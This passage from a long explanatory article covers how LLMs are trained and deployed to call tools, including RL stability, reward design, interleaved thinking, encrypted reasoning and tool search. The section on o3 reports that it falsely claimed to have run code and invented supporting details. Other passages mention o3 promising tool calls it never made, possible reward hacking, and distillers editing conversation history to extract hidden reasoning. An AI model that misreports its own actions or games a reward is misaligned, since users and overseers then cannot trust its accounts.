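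The shared advantage also means that GRPO penalizes a sensible first program if the rollout ends in gibberish and scores as a failure. Because the gibberish tends to come late, long rollouts are penalized most, and the model reverts to answering in a single turn.

To stabilize training, SimpleTIR excludes any rollout with a "void turn" from the update. In a void turn, the model writes neither a complete program nor a final answer. These turns are rare in successful rollouts and common in broken ones. With this filter, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 20.8% to 50.5%. Masking individual tokens with very low probabilities or very high ratios did not stabilize training, and reached only 23.3% and 26.3% respectively. Stopping a rollout at the first void turn, but still counting it as a failure, reached 26.1%, which suggests that penalizing good early turns was a large part of the problem.

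As Xue and colleagues acknowledge, the filter may not work for other kinds of task, where a useful turn need not contain a program or an answer. They also allowed at most ten turns, far fewer than the hundreds of calls a coding agent can make.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, found a different kind of collapse in models that took actions in small games and in the WebShop simulation. The models reasoned in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases whatever the situation, which the researchers call the "Echo Trap". The games included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a slippery grid. Most of the models had only 0.5 billion parameters.

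The standard deviation of the rewards often fell before the average reward did. In one run on Frozen Lake, it dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. This fits the Houston example, because comparing attempts at a task teaches the model nothing when they all end the same way.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the starting positions where the results varied most. On Frozen Lake with PPO, discarding the quarter with the least varied results delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and discarding half prevented it. They also dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model and allowed larger increases in the probability of good tokens.

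The models wrote less reasoning in these games as training went on, even though the prompt asked for it. On Sokoban, they averaged 307 tokens of reasoning at the start and about 90 after 200 steps. Removing the reasoning altogether barely changed the success rate, from 21.5% to 20.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward couldn't distinguish good reasoning from lucky trial and error, and they show examples where incoherent thoughts earned high rewards. Short-sighted play was often enough in these simple games, which may also have contributed. ReTool's responses became shorter too, but its accuracy rose, so a shorter chain of thought isn't necessarily a sign of collapse. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a follow-up from Wang's group, is about this loss of reasoning.

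### Rewarding or penalizing the calls themselves

An outcome reward gives no credit for a good call in a rollout that fails. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) consider this too crude when a model has several tools with different arguments, so they compare the model's calls with reference calls. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward has separate parts for the tool's name, the names of its arguments and their values. In the revenue example, a model that queries the sales database for total revenue instead of the monthly average would get the first two right and the third wrong. With an outcome reward, it would score the same as a model that made no call.

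Unlike outcome rewards, this method needs someone to supply the correct calls. It can also penalize a different route to the same answer. Search-R1 may have worked without this method because its model had only one tool, whose only argument was a query in ordinary language.

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides training methods by whether the signal comes from running the tool or from the model's final output. Running a tool can provide a signal without reference calls, since a program either runs or returns an error. In ToRL, correct answers tended to contain code that ran, so Li, Zou and Liu tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the code failed to run. This did not improve the results. They suspect that the model could avoid the penalty by writing programs so simple that they ran without errors but didn't solve the problem.

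Feng and colleagues also chose not to reward ReTool for writing code that runs, partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Neither paper shows that a model did this. Another system, THOR, rewards both the final answer and code that runs at each step, according to the survey of reward design.

For excessive calls, some researchers subtract a penalty. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, write it in general form as

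`μ · max(0, n_tool − n_max)`

where *n_tool* is the number of calls, *n_max* is the number allowed free of charge, and μ is the price of each further call. With two free calls, the model can use both the calculator and the database in the revenue example at no cost. But the rollouts with one or two needless searches about Houston would be free as well. To charge for those and not for useful calls, *n_max* would have to depend on the question.

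Cui and colleagues also investigated whether models still need their tools after training. They used models that read images and can call tools to enlarge part of a picture, read text or interpret a chart. They trained the same model with and without tools, four times each. The score with tools reached a higher peak, 0.76 compared with 0.72, but then declined, while the score without tools kept improving. Having tools available during a test helped most at step 125, when it added 6.4 percentage points, but the gain later fell to 3.6. The researchers infer that the model had learned to do part of the tools' work itself.

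It did so only when the necessary information was already in its view of the image. If a tool worked from a sharper version of the image, training could not replace the tool. Similarly, in the revenue question, a model can learn to multiply 150 by 50 without a calculator, but it can't work out a sales figure that exists only in a database.

Tool-to-Self makes this replacement a goal. During reinforcement learning, the harness gradually withholds more of the tools' results. When a result is withheld, the model has to write a prediction of it and is rewarded for matching the real one, which the harness obtains in the background. The model therefore learns to produce tool output, which Search-R1 prevents by masking that output during training. Across 13 benchmarks, the trained model beat most of the tool-using models it was compared with, without calling any tools itself, and ran 3.6 times as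 fast as it did with tool calls.

### Which decisions the reward teaches

An outcome reward most clearly affects whether a model calls a tool. During the first 100 steps of ToRL's training, the share of answers with code rose from 40% to 80%, and Search-R1's model also searched more as training went on. These increases don't show that the models learned to judge when a call is worthwhile. ReTool's model wrote code for nearly every problem, and code was useful for most of them. Testing its judgement would have required many questions like the one about Houston.

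The evidence on tool-call arguments is stronger. More of ToRL's programs ran without errors as training progressed, even though the reward in the main experiments depended only on the answer. The order of steps and the amount of thinking also changed without explicit instruction. ReTool's model began calling its tool earlier and writing shorter responses. These experiments show little about how models choose between tools, because each model had only one.

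The model learned when to stop within limits set by the harness. To save computation, ToRL ran only one program by default, so the model couldn't learn from the output of a second. Raising the limit to two increased average accuracy by about two points but slowed training further.

The harness also controlled what entered the context. ToRL passed on only the last line of an error message. Search-R1 returned three passages per search. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5% when trained with one passage per search, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues think one passage often misses the answer, while five include so much irrelevant text that the model may learn to ignore its search results.

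None of the three systems let the model remove anything from its context or delegate work to another model. All three ran every call they could parse, up to the limit, either in a sandbox or on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. No call needed a person's approval, so the models could not learn when to ask for it.

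## 2025: o3, Claude 4 and open models that reason between tool calls

Search-R1, ToRL and ReTool each gave a model one tool. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, that could combine all the tools in ChatGPT, including web search, a Python interpreter and image generation. OpenAI (2025) says it used reinforcement learning to train both models to use tools and "to reason about when to use them". The announcement does not describe the training tasks or rewards.

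### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI gave the example of a user asking how California's energy use that summer would compare with the previous year's. The model could search for utility data, write Python code to make a forecast, draw a graph and explain the forecast. If a search found too little, it could try another. Answers typically took less than a minute, compared with 5 to 30 minutes for deep research. The models could also manipulate images while reasoning, for example by rotating a photo of a whiteboard or zooming in on part of it.

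With a Python interpreter, o3 averaged 98.4% on the 2025 AIME and o4-mini 99.5%. OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier. For example, a person needs a clever argument to count the numbers below a million that have some property, but a short program can test every number. The scores show that the models could write useful programs, but not how much the training in tool use contributed. ReTool had measured the effect of such training by comparing versions of the same model.

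Browsing creates a different problem for tests, because the answers may be online. OpenAI blocked websites from which it had seen models copy answers. It also used another reasoning model to check every attempt for pages whose main purpose was to answer that exact question, such as a leaked grading key, and counted any flagged attempt as wrong. Textbooks and research papers that happened to contain the answer were allowed, since a careful person might also consult them.

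OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* warns that the models can call tools in the wrong order, for example by trying to create a file in a folder that doesn't exist yet. For common tasks, it recommends writing the order into the prompt. For a refund, the prompt would tell the model to confirm delivery, check the refund policy, create the refund and then notify the customer. This gives the developer some control over the order, but the model can still depart from the instructions.

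The guide also gives a rough limit on the number of tools. As of May 2025, OpenAI considered fewer than about 100 tools, with fewer than about 20 arguments each, to be within the range the models had seen in training. Anthropic had recommended no more than three to five tools for Claude 3's legacy format.

Some older prompting methods had become unnecessary and sometimes harmful. ReAct's usual format required a thought before every action, but OpenAI advises developers not to ask o3 or o4-mini to plan more before each tool call, because the models already reason at that point and the request may make the results worse.

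The makers of Cursor, a code editor, had a similar problem with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. They had prompted models to be thorough when gathering information. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, this had helped older models, but on small tasks it made GPT-5 search repeatedly for information it already had. After Cursor softened the wording, GPT-5 became better at deciding when to search.

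ChatGPT no longer offers o3 or o4-mini, and OpenAI has deprecated both in its API.

### When o3 claimed to have used a tool

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tools. The model often claimed to have run Python code to reach an answer. When users questioned this, it sometimes invented details to support the claim, such as the laptop it had supposedly used.

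Transluce suggested several possible causes. One is that a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize a false account of how the model got them. In the revenue question, a model could multiply 150 by 50 in text, claim to have used a calculator, and still receive the full reward. Another is that a model trained with tools may keep writing as if it had them when they are missing. Imitating a code interpreter in text might help it reach the right answer on some training tasks.

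Transluce also pointed out that o3's context doesn't include its reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asks how it calculated a number, only the number is still in context, so the model must either answer that it doesn't know or make up an explanation. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* confirms that the reasoning is discarded between turns. Transluce had no access to o3's training, so it couldn't test how much each cause contributed.

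OpenAI's function-calling guide warns that o3 may be more prone to hallucination than other models, and that it sometimes promises to call a tool in the background or in a later turn but doesn't do so. The guide suggests telling the model in the prompt to make any necessary call immediately.

### Interleaved thinking in Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 with a feature called interleaved thinking, which lets the model think again after each tool result. Claude 3.7 could think only once, before its first tool call. Anthropic illustrates the difference with the revenue question:

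| Run of the model | Thinking once at the start | Interleaved thinking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Thinks that it should multiply and then check the database; calls the calculator | Thinks that it should multiply first; calls the calculator |
| Second, after the result 7500 | Queries the database without thinking | Thinks that it has $7,500 and should now query the database; does so |
| Third, after the result 5200 | Answers without thinking | Thinks that $7,500 is 44% more than $5,200; answers |

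Both versions make the same two calls and give the same answer. Anthropic notes that interleaving changes where the thinking appears, and that a model can chain tool calls without it. But in the first version, Claude has to work out the 44% while writing the answer, and it has no separate place to reason about an unexpected result, such as a figure in euros. Interleaved thinking gives it a place to do this without the extra call that the "think" tool required.

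At first, developers had to turn on interleaved thinking with a special header in each request. They also set a token budget for thinking. Without interleaving, the budget covered one API response, but with interleaving it could cover all the thinking between the user's question and the final answer. Anthropic charges for thinking tokens as output, even when it doesn't show them to the developer.

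### Why the whole loop is one turn

The revenue question takes three API requests if the caller runs both tools. The API treats each tool result as a user message because the caller sends it, so someone reading the message list might count three user messages and three replies.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the main documentation page on the feature, counts all of this as one assistant turn. A tool call only pauses Claude's response, so the turn continues until Claude has answered the user. OpenAI counts turns the same way in its guide to the Responses API, the interface it recommends for reasoning models.

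This definition limits what the caller can change, because Anthropic requires the same thinking mode throughout a turn. If the caller turns thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, the API disables thinking for that request without returning an error. A developer could easily miss this unless they check whether the response contains any thinking.

The definition also determines how long the model keeps its reasoning. With o3 and o4-mini, the reasoning stays available while the model is calling tools, and OpenAI's servers remove it once the user sends a new message. Claude 4 originally worked the same way. Anthropic's Opus models have kept the thinking from all earlier turns by default since Opus 4.5, and its Sonnet models since Sonnet 4.6. This retained thinking takes up room in the context window like the rest of the conversation.

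### Sending back reasoning the caller can't read

OpenAI and Anthropic don't show callers the full chain of thought, so they return it in a form that the caller can store but not read. The caller then sends it back with the tool result.

OpenAI's Responses API returns a list of items. For the revenue question, the first response might contain these two, in shortened form:

```
[
  {
    "type": "reasoning",
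    "id": "rs_01",
    "encrypted_content": "gAAAAABoISQ2..."
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "call_id": "call_01",
    "name": "calculate",
    "arguments": "{\"expression\": \"150 * 50\"}"
  }
]
```

The caller's program runs the calculator and adds a third item with the identifier `call_01` and the result, 7500. It then sends everything back, and the model continues with its earlier reasoning and the result in its context.

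OpenAI offers two ways to do this. By default, it stores the reasoning on its servers, and the caller only has to send the identifier of the previous response. Some organizations can't let OpenAI store their data, so they receive the reasoning in encrypted form, as in the example. When they send it back, OpenAI's servers decrypt it in memory, use it for the next response and discard it. In 2026, OpenAI still recommended both methods for GPT-5.5.

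In Claude's API, the signature on each thinking block contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The readable part of the block is either a summary written by a different model or empty. When the caller returns the block, Anthropic's servers decrypt the signature and put the original reasoning back into the context. If the readable part was empty and the caller adds text to it, the API ignores that text.

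The API may reject the request if the caller edits, reorders or leaves out blocks from the current turn. A common mistake is to keep only blocks labelled as thinking. This drops "redacted" blocks, which have a different label and contain reasoning that Anthropic has hidden completely for safety reasons.

OpenAI's users have run into similar errors. In a forum thread titled *Responses API*, developers report that the API rejects a function call sent back without the reasoning item that came with it. Another thread, *Responses API Context Management*, quotes OpenAI's documentation, which requires callers returning a function result to include all reasoning items since the last user message.

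Under these rules, developers lose a form of control they had in 2022, when Yao and colleagues turned a failed ALFWorld game into a success by deleting a false sentence from one of ReAct's thoughts. A developer using Claude can't do this, because the version of the thought that the model uses is encrypted. With seven of its most recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also checks the text before each returned thinking block, and the API may return an error if the caller has changed the tools or an earlier message. The caller can still influence the next thought by adding a message or returning a different tool result.

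Keeping the reasoning can also reduce costs. Providers save the results of processing the start of a prompt and charge less when a later request begins with the same text. Removing old reasoning changes that text, so the provider must reprocess everything after the change. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API can't carry reasoning between requests. In OpenAI's tests, switching from it to the Responses API raised the use of saved results from 40% to 80%. OpenAI charged 75% less for saved input with o4-mini. If those percentages are shares of the input tokens, the cost of input fell from 70% to 40% of the full price.

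### Open-weight models

Reasoning between tool calls is easier to observe in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models under the name gpt-oss. Their message format has three channels: `analysis` for reasoning, `commentary` for calls to the developer's functions, and `final` for the answer to the user.

For the revenue question, a gpt-oss model might write an `analysis` message about the multiplication, then a `commentary` message that calls the calculator, then another `analysis` message once the result is in the context. OpenAI tells developers to keep the earlier `analysis` messages in the context until the model gives its final answer, and then to drop them. None of this text is encrypted, so developers can read or edit all of it, but they also have to write the code that keeps or removes it.

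DeepSeek had planned to add tools to its reasoning models after R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains why this required managing the context differently. R1 discarded its reasoning whenever a new message arrived. Each tool result is a new message, so the model had to reason through the whole problem again after every call. V3.2 discards its reasoning only when the user sends a new message, and even then it keeps the tool calls and their results.

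This rule depends on the harness labelling messages correctly. Roo Code and Terminus, two programs for running coding agents, send tool results as if the user had written them. V3.2 then treats every result as a new question and discards its reasoning. DeepSeek recommends using non-thinking models in such programs.

The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps its reasoning for longer than V3.2 did. V3.2 had to reconstruct its understanding of a long task after every user message, so V4 keeps all earlier reasoning when it uses tools, even after the user writes again. In conversations without tools, V4 still discards earlier reasoning to save space.

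The Chinese company MiniMax released its M2 model on 27 October 2025. According to figures that Willison (2025) quotes, it has about 200 billion parameters but uses 10 billion for each token. The company first trained its M2 models to imitate transcripts in which thinking alternates with actions and results, then used reinforcement learning. Part of the reward depended on how quickly the model completed a task, to encourage it to run independent tool calls at the same time.

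A week after the release, MiniMax (2025) complained that many developers were running M2 incorrectly by dropping its reasoning between requests. This happened mainly because many programs used OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which had no place for reasoning. Anthropic's format did, but many applications still left the reasoning out when they used that format with other companies' models. MiniMax added a separate reasoning field to its own version of OpenAI's format and began helping other companies support it.

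Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The company had trained the model to alternate between reasoning and function calls, and reported that the model could make 200 to 300 calls in a row without human help. The systems in the academic studies had allowed about ten at most. A run this long gives the model many more chances to use its earlier conclusions, but also fills the context with old reasoning.

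### How much the earlier reasoning helps

Several developers have measured what happens when a model loses its earlier reasoning. In an academic test, *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. They ran their model once with its earlier thoughts carried forward and once with only the tool outputs. The other results in the table come from companies testing their own models. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, and xBench is another benchmark for agents. All figures are percentages.

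| Measured by | Model | Benchmark | Reasoning dropped | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | τ²-bench | 64 | 87 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | BrowseComp | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | GAIA | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | SWE-bench Verified | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | τ-bench retail | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| He and colleagues | DeepTool | AIME 2025 | 25.8 | 30.0 |

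OpenAI also reported an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench from including the reasoning items, without stating whether this means percentage points.

All the results improved, by between about 2 and 23 points. MiniMax doesn't explain why the gain is largest on τ²-bench. One possible reason is that the customer in τ²-bench writes several messages, so a model that drops its reasoning each time has to work out the customer's problem and the applicable rules again. A bug fix in SWE-bench starts from a single description, and much of what the model learns remains visible in the code and test results.

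The company figures warrant some caution because MiniMax and OpenAI were both encouraging developers to use interfaces that preserve reasoning, and MiniMax doesn't report how many times it ran each test. A study by He and colleagues averaged eight attempts per problem and found gains on all seven of its benchmarks. On AIME 2025, however, the 4.2-point difference is little more than one problem out of 30.

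These tests also don't separate two effects of removing a model's reasoning between tool calls. OpenAI says it trained o3 and o4-mini with that reasoning preserved, so removing it takes away information and also creates a situation that was rare or absent in training. Removing it might do less harm to a model trained to work without it. Separating the two effects would require training one model with the reasoning kept and another with it dropped.

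Keeping the reasoning doesn't always help outside tool use. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested this in conversations with Qwen3.8-Flash, an Alibaba model that can keep its reasoning between ordinary messages. When the model kept its earlier reasoning, its average score was lower in three of the four settings (social role-play, emotional support and asking for donations) but rose from 0.51 to 0.57 in the fourth, a bargaining task.

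This conflicts with Anthropic's statement that preserving thinking doesn't hurt performance, though Anthropic was writing about Claude and gives no figures. It fits OpenAI's advice better. OpenAI says its models don't need reasoning from earlier turns in a typical conversation, because it trained them to answer without it, but do need it when a tool call interrupts a turn.

DeepTool also provides evidence about thinking between calls, as opposed to remembering those thoughts. It compares two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one trained on examples with thinking at each step and the other on examples without any thinking. The first scored 38.3% on AIME 2024 and the second 15.0%. On GPQA's science questions, the gap was only 1.7 points. But the second model didn't think at the start either, so the experiment doesn't show how much better interleaved thinking is than one long stretch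 of thinking before the first call.

To make the examples, He and colleagues had a reasoning model turn written solutions into a series of thoughts, programs and results. They deliberately introduced errors into some steps, either by corrupting the program or by returning a false error, such as a timeout, for an unaltered one. The model could then learn from examples of recovery.

They followed this with reinforcement learning that scored each step separately. A step received 0 if its format was wrong. Otherwise, its reward measured how closely the model's program *a* matched a reference program *a\**:

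`r = 2M / (|a| + |a*|)`

Here *M* is the number of characters in matching blocks, and the bars denote length. The thoughts received no score, so the model could reason in any way that led to a similar program. For the revenue question, with `150 * 50` as the reference, the call `150*50` would score 12/14, or about 0.86. The equally correct `50*150` would score only 6/14, or about 0.43, because the matching blocks have to appear in the same order.

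This second stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 70.4% to 84.7% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but lowered it from 68.1% to 64.0% on the AMC competition. Most of the gain on AIME had already come from the worked examples.

### Where the loop runs

On 21 May 2025 OpenAI added more hosted tools to the Responses API. These tools run on OpenAI's servers, so the caller doesn't have to supply code for them. The hosted tools included a Python interpreter, a search engine for the caller's files and an image generator. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) also announced that o3 and o4-mini could now call tools "directly within their chain-of-thought" through the API, as they already did in ChatGPT.

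The phrase describes the order of the text, in which tool calls and results appear between passages of reasoning. The model doesn't run the tools itself. When o3 calls the hosted interpreter, a program on OpenAI's servers runs the code and adds the output to the context. Anthropic's servers handle web search in much the same way.

Suppose the revenue question uses the hosted Python interpreter, but the sales database belongs to the caller. The steps are as follows:

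1. The caller sends the question, with both tools available.
2. The model reasons about the multiplication and writes Python code. OpenAI's server runs it, returns 7500 to the model and runs the model again.
3. The model reasons about the result and calls the database function. OpenAI's server has no access to the database, so it ends the response and returns the call, together with the reasoning item.
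4. The caller's program runs the query and sends back 5200 with the reasoning item.
5. The model compares the two figures and answers.

The model runs three times, as it did when the caller supplied both tools, but the caller now makes only two requests. If both tools were hosted, one request would be enough. OpenAI added a background mode for such requests because a reasoning model can take several minutes to finish and an ordinary connection might drop before then.

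A third arrangement uses the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The caller gives OpenAI the address of an MCP server, which may belong to another company. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks to add a skincare product to a shopping cart. The model writes the call, OpenAI's server forwards it to the shop's MCP server, and the shop's software updates the cart.

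| Kind of tool | Who runs the loop | Who executes the call |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted tool | The model's provider | The model's provider |
| Tool on a remote MCP server | The model's provider | The operator of the MCP server |
| The caller's own function | The caller | The caller |

The loop can move to the provider's servers without any change to the model. OpenAI also made its new tools available to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models. Training affects when the model calls a tool and how it uses the result. The type of tool determines whose program executes the call, and in all three arrangements that program is separate from the neural network.

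Hosted tools are convenient, but they give the developer less opportunity to intervene. A developer's own function can check the arguments, reject a query or require a person's approval before running anything. With a hosted interpreter, the code may already have run by the time the developer's program receives the response. For remote MCP servers, OpenAI provides a `require_approval` setting. The example in its function-calling guide sets this to `never`, so calls to that server run without approval.

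## Late 2025 to 2026: thinking, tool search, context and delegation pass to the model

Claude 3.7 and the first Claude 4 models let the caller set a thinking budget in tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens and recommends starting at 16,000 or more for complex tasks. With a budget set, Claude thinks on every request. Anthropic's newer models no longer offer this mode, though the company still describes it as useful for work that needs predictable response times or precise control over cost.

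### From a thinking budget to an effort level

Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, released in early 2026, support adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each request whether to think and how much. They also accept a fixed budget, though Anthropic has deprecated the setting. From Claude 4.7 on, the API rejects it with an error, and developers have to replace this part of a request:

```
"thinking": {"type": "enabled", "budget_tokens": 10000}
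```

with this:

```
"thinking": {"type": "adaptive"},
"output_config": {"effort": "high"}
```

The effort levels run from `low`, where Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, to `max`, where its thinking can be any length. No level guarantees that Claude will think. Anthropic says that most of the reasoning in a tool loop typically comes right after the user's message, and that even at `max` Claude can skip thinking on requests that only process tool results. On the revenue question, it might think before calling the calculator, then write the database query and the answer without thinking again. Claude 3.7 had to work in this order.

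The caller still has one strict limit, `max_tokens`, which covers thinking and visible text together in each request. At 16,000, the three requests in the revenue question could produce up to 48,000 tokens in total. Claude can also use up the limit while thinking and stop before it reaches the answer.

The table shows how the settings changed across Anthropic's models.

| Claude models | Fixed thinking budget | Can the caller turn thinking off? | Forced tool use |
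|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | The only thinking mode | Yes; off by default | Accepted, except with a fixed budget |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Accepted but deprecated | Yes; off by default | Accepted, except with a fixed budget |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Rejected | Yes; off by default | Accepted |
| Sonnet 5 | Rejected | Yes; on by default | Accepted |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | Only at `high` effort or below | Accepted |
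| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Rejected | No | Accepted |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Rejected | Only the thinking at the start, at `high` effort or below | Rejected |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Rejected | No | Rejected |

Turning thinking off can interfere with tool calls, even on models that allow it. With thinking off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a call as plain text, which a harness looking for a structured record would miss. Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary call if the request also specifies JSON output. This may be because these models were trained to call tools mostly with thinking on.

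OpenAI has made a similar change. GPT-5.6 has an effort level called `none`, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support it. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still support it. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can't call tools through the older Chat Completions API.

### The end of forced tool calls

Suppose a developer wants every answer about revenue to rest on a database query. With Claude Fable 5, the request can name the tool that the model must call:

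```
"model": "claude-fable-5",
"tools": [{"name": "query_sales", ...}],
"tool_choice": {"type": "tool", "name": "query_sales"}
```

Claude Fable 5.1 rejects this with an error. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers to leave the choice of tool on `auto`, name the tool in the instructions and make the schema strict:

```
"model": "claude-fable-5-1",
"tools": [{"name": "query_sales", "strict": true, ...}],
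"tool_choice": {"type": "auto"},
"messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "How does $7,500 compare
  with average monthly revenue? Call query_sales first."}]
```

The strict schema guarantees the form of the arguments if Claude makes the call, but it doesn't guarantee that Claude will make it. If an application needs a particular call at a particular point, Anthropic suggests adding a system message after the user's latest message. Claude treats a system message as an instruction from the developer, with more authority than the user's. Anthropic's example is a shop assistant that must search the help centre before answering a question about returns. The system message tells Claude that the application requires the search and that the response must begin with that search.

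A developer who can't accept the remaining risk could have the program run the search itself and put the result in the context. This works well for a fixed lookup, but less well if the model has to write the query.

Callers can't force a tool call on these models. Many developers forced calls only to get an answer in a fixed format, and Anthropic has a separate JSON output setting for that. Callers can still prevent calls by using the `none` setting, which forbids all tools, or by leaving a tool out of the request or withdrawing it later.

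### Checks on altered history

Callers have to send Claude's encrypted thinking blocks back during a tool loop, and for some recent models, the API also checks that the content before each block hasn't changed. Each block's signature is tied to the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages. If any of these differ when the block comes back, the API rejects the request by default. The caller can instead have the API remove the affected block and every later thinking block, and let the model continue without them.

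The following table draws on the guide for developers from Anthropic.

| Change since the last request | Thinking blocks after the change |
|---|---|
| Add a message at the end | Valid |
| Change the effort level, `tool_choice` or `max_tokens` | Valid |
| Remove the oldest thinking blocks | Valid |
| Let Anthropic's server summarize or clear old content | Valid |
| Update the time of day in the system prompt | Invalid |
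| Add an ordinary tool, or edit or remove one | Invalid |
| Delete a reminder added to an earlier message | Invalid |
| Remove a thinking block from the middle | Invalid |
| Use an image link that now returns a different picture | Invalid |

Many of the invalid changes are ordinary engineering practices. For example, a harness might add the reminder "you haven't updated the user in a while" after a tool result and delete it on the next request so that reminders don't pile up, but that deletion now causes an error.

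Anthropic gives two related reasons for the check. The developer guide says it prevents someone from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly hostile, set. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* focuses on distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. The thinking blocks are encrypted, but a user who edited the conversation before a block could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic says distillers do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that models trained this way can gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards.

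The company acknowledges that editing the history also has legitimate uses. It first introduced the check for API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. For these accounts, the check covers Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. On some of these models, a further rule prevents an unrelated account from reading a thinking block, and the API drops the block without an error.

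The check moves control from the caller to Anthropic, which wrote the rule for which blocks are valid and enforces it on its servers. Claude doesn't determine which blocks are valid.

### Tool search

A harness normally puts the definition of every available tool into the context, which becomes unmanageable with hundreds of tools. If a company connects its model to 200 tools and each definition takes 300 tokens, the model reads 60,000 tokens of definitions on every run, most of them irrelevant to the question.

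With tool search, the caller leaves most tool definitions out of the context and gives the model a tool for searching them. For the revenue question, the model might search for "sales revenue" and find `query_sales`. The full definition then enters the context, and the model can call the tool as usual. If the search loads three definitions, they take up 900 tokens instead of 60,000, plus the tokens the search itself uses.

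With tool search, the caller still decides which tools exist, but the model's query now determines which ones it can see in detail. A bad query can therefore leave the model without a tool it needs, much as a failed Wikipedia search could leave ReAct without the passage it needed.

In Anthropic's API, the caller marks a tool as deferred with `defer_loading`. A deferred tool that nothing in the conversation has referred to doesn't count as part of the history, so a harness that discovers new tools partway through a session can add them this way and still pass the check on thinking blocks. The caller can also make a deferred tool available directly, without waiting for the model to search.

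OpenAI's *Model guidance* provides some indirect evidence that a smaller context helps. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. These results suggest that irrelevant text can make a model perform worse as well as cost more. OpenAI also advises developers to show the model only the tools relevant to the task, but the tests changed the prompts rather than adding tool search, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from tool definitions or whether a model can reliably find the right tools.

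### Programmatic tool calling

In an ordinary loop, every tool result goes back to the model, which then writes the next call. Programmatic tool calling lets the model write a program that makes the calls. OpenAI released this feature with GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July 2026 according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The model writes the program in JavaScript, and OpenAI's servers run it.

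Suppose a company has 40 shops and wants to know which ones earn less than $5,200 a month on average. The program might look like this in simplified form:

```
const shops = await list_shops();
const revenue = await Promise.all(
  shops.map(s => query_sales({shop: s.id,
                              measure: "average_monthly_revenue"})));
return shops.filter((s, i) => revenue[i] < 5200).map(s => s.name);
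```

The steps are as follows:

1. The model writes the program and ends its run.
2. OpenAI's server starts the program. When it reaches a function that belongs to the caller, such as `query_sales`, the server passes the call on.
3. The caller's software runs the query and returns the result to the program.
4. The program filters the 40 results and returns a short list of names.
5. The model runs a second time and writes an answer from the list.

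Without this feature, a model that can make parallel calls would need three runs: one to list the shops, one to write 40 queries, and one to answer. But all 40 results would enter its context, taking up 20,000 tokens at 500 tokens each, whereas the list of names might take 100.

This saving also removes the judgement that interleaved thinking had added. If one shop reports its revenue in euros, a model that reads the result can stop and look for an exchange rate. The program above compares the number with 5,200 regardless, unless the model thought to include a currency check when writing it.

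HuggingGPT's plans had the same limitation in 2023. A program is more flexible because it can contain conditions and loops, but it is still a workflow because its code fixes the path. Unlike in the workflows of 2024, the model writes that code for a single task.

OpenAI recommends the feature for work such as filtering, joining and ranking large amounts of data. It recommends direct calls when one call is enough, when each result may change the next step, or when an action needs approval. Callers decide which tools a program may use. OpenAI says that making the feature available, or telling the model to use it efficiently, is not enough for the model to choose well between the two methods, and that the prompt should specify which stage of the work to run as a program.

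OpenAI tells developers to compare both methods on their own tasks, and to count fewer calls or tokens as an improvement only if the final answer is still good enough. It warns that even when a program returns the right records, the model may leave a required field out of its answer.

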